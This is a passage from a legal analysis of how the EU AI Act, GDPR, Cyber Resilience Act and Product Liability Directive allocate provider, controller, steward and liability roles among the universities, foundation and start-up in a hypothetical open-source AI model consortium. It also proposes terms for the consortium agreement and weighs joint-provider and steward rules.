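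The result would change if University A had supplied the model commercially, for example by charging the start-up for it, and a defect in the model had caused the harm. The university would then be the manufacturer of a defective component, and both it and the start-up would be liable for the same damage. The customer could claim all €300,000 from the university. If national law put three quarters of the responsibility on the start-up, the university could then recover €225,000 from it. But if the start-up had gone bankrupt, the university would probably bear the whole loss.

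Universities B and C also helped develop the model, and the directive's definition of a manufacturer does not require a developer to release the product under its own name. Their best defence is that they did not place the model on the market. This defence is strong if University A alone made the agreement with the start-up, but weak if all three signed as suppliers.

Anyone who presents themselves as a product's manufacturer by putting their name on it counts as its manufacturer. In *Fennia v Philips* (2022), which concerned a coffee machine that another company had made, the Court of Justice held under the old directive that putting one's name on a product, or allowing someone else to, was enough. If the start-up sold the model under the foundation's name with its permission, an injured customer could argue that the foundation counts as the manufacturer. Thanking the foundation in the documentation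 would not create this risk.

| Party | AI Act | GDPR | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University A | Likely provider of the model | Joint controller of the training text | Likely steward of the software | Liable only if it supplies the model commercially |
| University B | Not the provider | Joint controller of the training text | Contributor | Good defence if it did not supply the model |
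| University C | Not the provider | Controller only if it helped to choose the data | Contributor | Good defence if it did not supply the model |
| Foundation | Not the provider | Not a controller | Probably not a steward | Not liable, unless a commercial product carries its name |
| Start-up | Provider of the chat service, not of the model | Controller of customers' conversations | Manufacturer if it supplies an app | Liable as manufacturer of the chat service |

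### What a consortium can agree today

The consortium can choose University A as the provider in its founding agreement, without waiting for a change in the AI Act, and give the university what a provider needs. A grant agreement like OpenEuroLLM's may not be enough.

The agreement should give University A control over the first release, including any early checkpoint. It could simply require University A's written approval before anyone supplies weights outside the consortium. University A also needs the power to delay a release if a safety test goes badly, even if the other partners want to meet a deadline.

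University A also needs records from the other partners. University B should list the source of each dataset before training on it begins, and every partner should report the compute it uses, including to generate synthetic data. University A should hold a full copy of the weights and the training logs. If the start-up discovers an incident, it should tell University A within hours, because some laws allow only one to three days to report it.

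This work costs money after the grant ends. An injured person can generally bring a product liability claim for up to ten years after a product goes on the market. If a three-year project releases its model after two and a half years, University A would have to keep the records for nine and a half years without project funding. Losing them could be expensive, because a court presumes a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. The partners could set aside part of the original budget for storage, security and a staff member to answer requests.

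Finally, the agreement should name a permanent institution to take over the weights, records, repository account and contact address when the consortium dissolves. BigScience could have used such a clause to name a successor for BLOOM. Under the CRA, a manufacturer that is about to close and can no longer comply must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. The partners can promise to do the same for their model.

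### What the agreement cannot do

The agreement does not bind the Commission. If University A signs as provider but the start-up controls the weights and decides on releases, the Commission could treat the start-up as the provider. A new company with no staff, money or access to the records would be an even less convincing provider.

A contract also cannot remove the rights of people outside it. The GDPR lets people exercise their data protection rights against any joint controller, and the Product Liability Directive bars liable parties from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. The partners can agree to repay each other, but that promise is worth little if the partner who made it cannot pay. Some countries' courts may also refuse to enforce a promise to pay someone else's regulatory fine.

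Without a signed agreement, nobody would have a clear duty to write the reports. New York might treat an agreement as evidence of "acting in concert", but the partners' emails and shared code would probably show the same thing, so that risk is a poor reason to avoid one.

### Would joint providers or stewards work in AI law?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal to add either role to the AI Act. Open-source groups have mainly sought exemptions. In 2023, during negotiations on the Act, organisations including Hugging Face, GitHub and EleutherAI asked legislators to clarify that developing open-source AI components together would not by itself bring the developers under the Act. This would have protected contributors, but would not have identified who is responsible for a finished model. Orrick reports that the Commission may publish guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act fit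 together. Such guidance could explain how a steward's duties relate to a provider's, but it could not create a new kind of provider.

A joint-provider rule could follow Article 26 of the GDPR. Partners that jointly decide on a model's design and release would divide the duties among themselves, and the Commission could approach any of them. This would close the gap when one partner controls the training and another controls the release. Wealthy partners would also find it harder to leave all the duties with a shell company.

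The main objection is that the rule could reach too far. The academy in *Wirtschaftsakademie* became jointly responsible by running a page and choosing some settings. A similar approach in AI law might cover a foundation that set a deadline or a university that recommended a dataset, and either might then refuse to help. A partner could also become responsible for documents that only another partner could write. Legislators could reduce both problems by covering only parties that share control over the main training decisions or the release, and by limiting each party's duties to its own part of the work.

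A steward role would suit a permanent non-profit that supports open models without selling them. It could keep the training summary, answer the Commission and publish known problems without risking a fine. But the role would not help informal groups if stewards had to be legal persons, as the CRA requires. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, an article for the open-source Eclipse Foundation, notes that the role has raised many questions even in software, because no law had defined it before.

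The steward role would be risky for the most capable models. A steward can encourage developers to repair faulty software, and users can install the new version, but nobody can repair copies of weights that people have already downloaded. To avoid a provider's fines, a company could also pay a non-profit to release a powerful model. It would therefore make sense to limit the role to models without systemic risk. The AI Act's open-source exemptions already remove most of the duties for those models, so the benefit would be modest. Recognising joint providers would help more, because it would cover large projects in which several institutions share the decisions.
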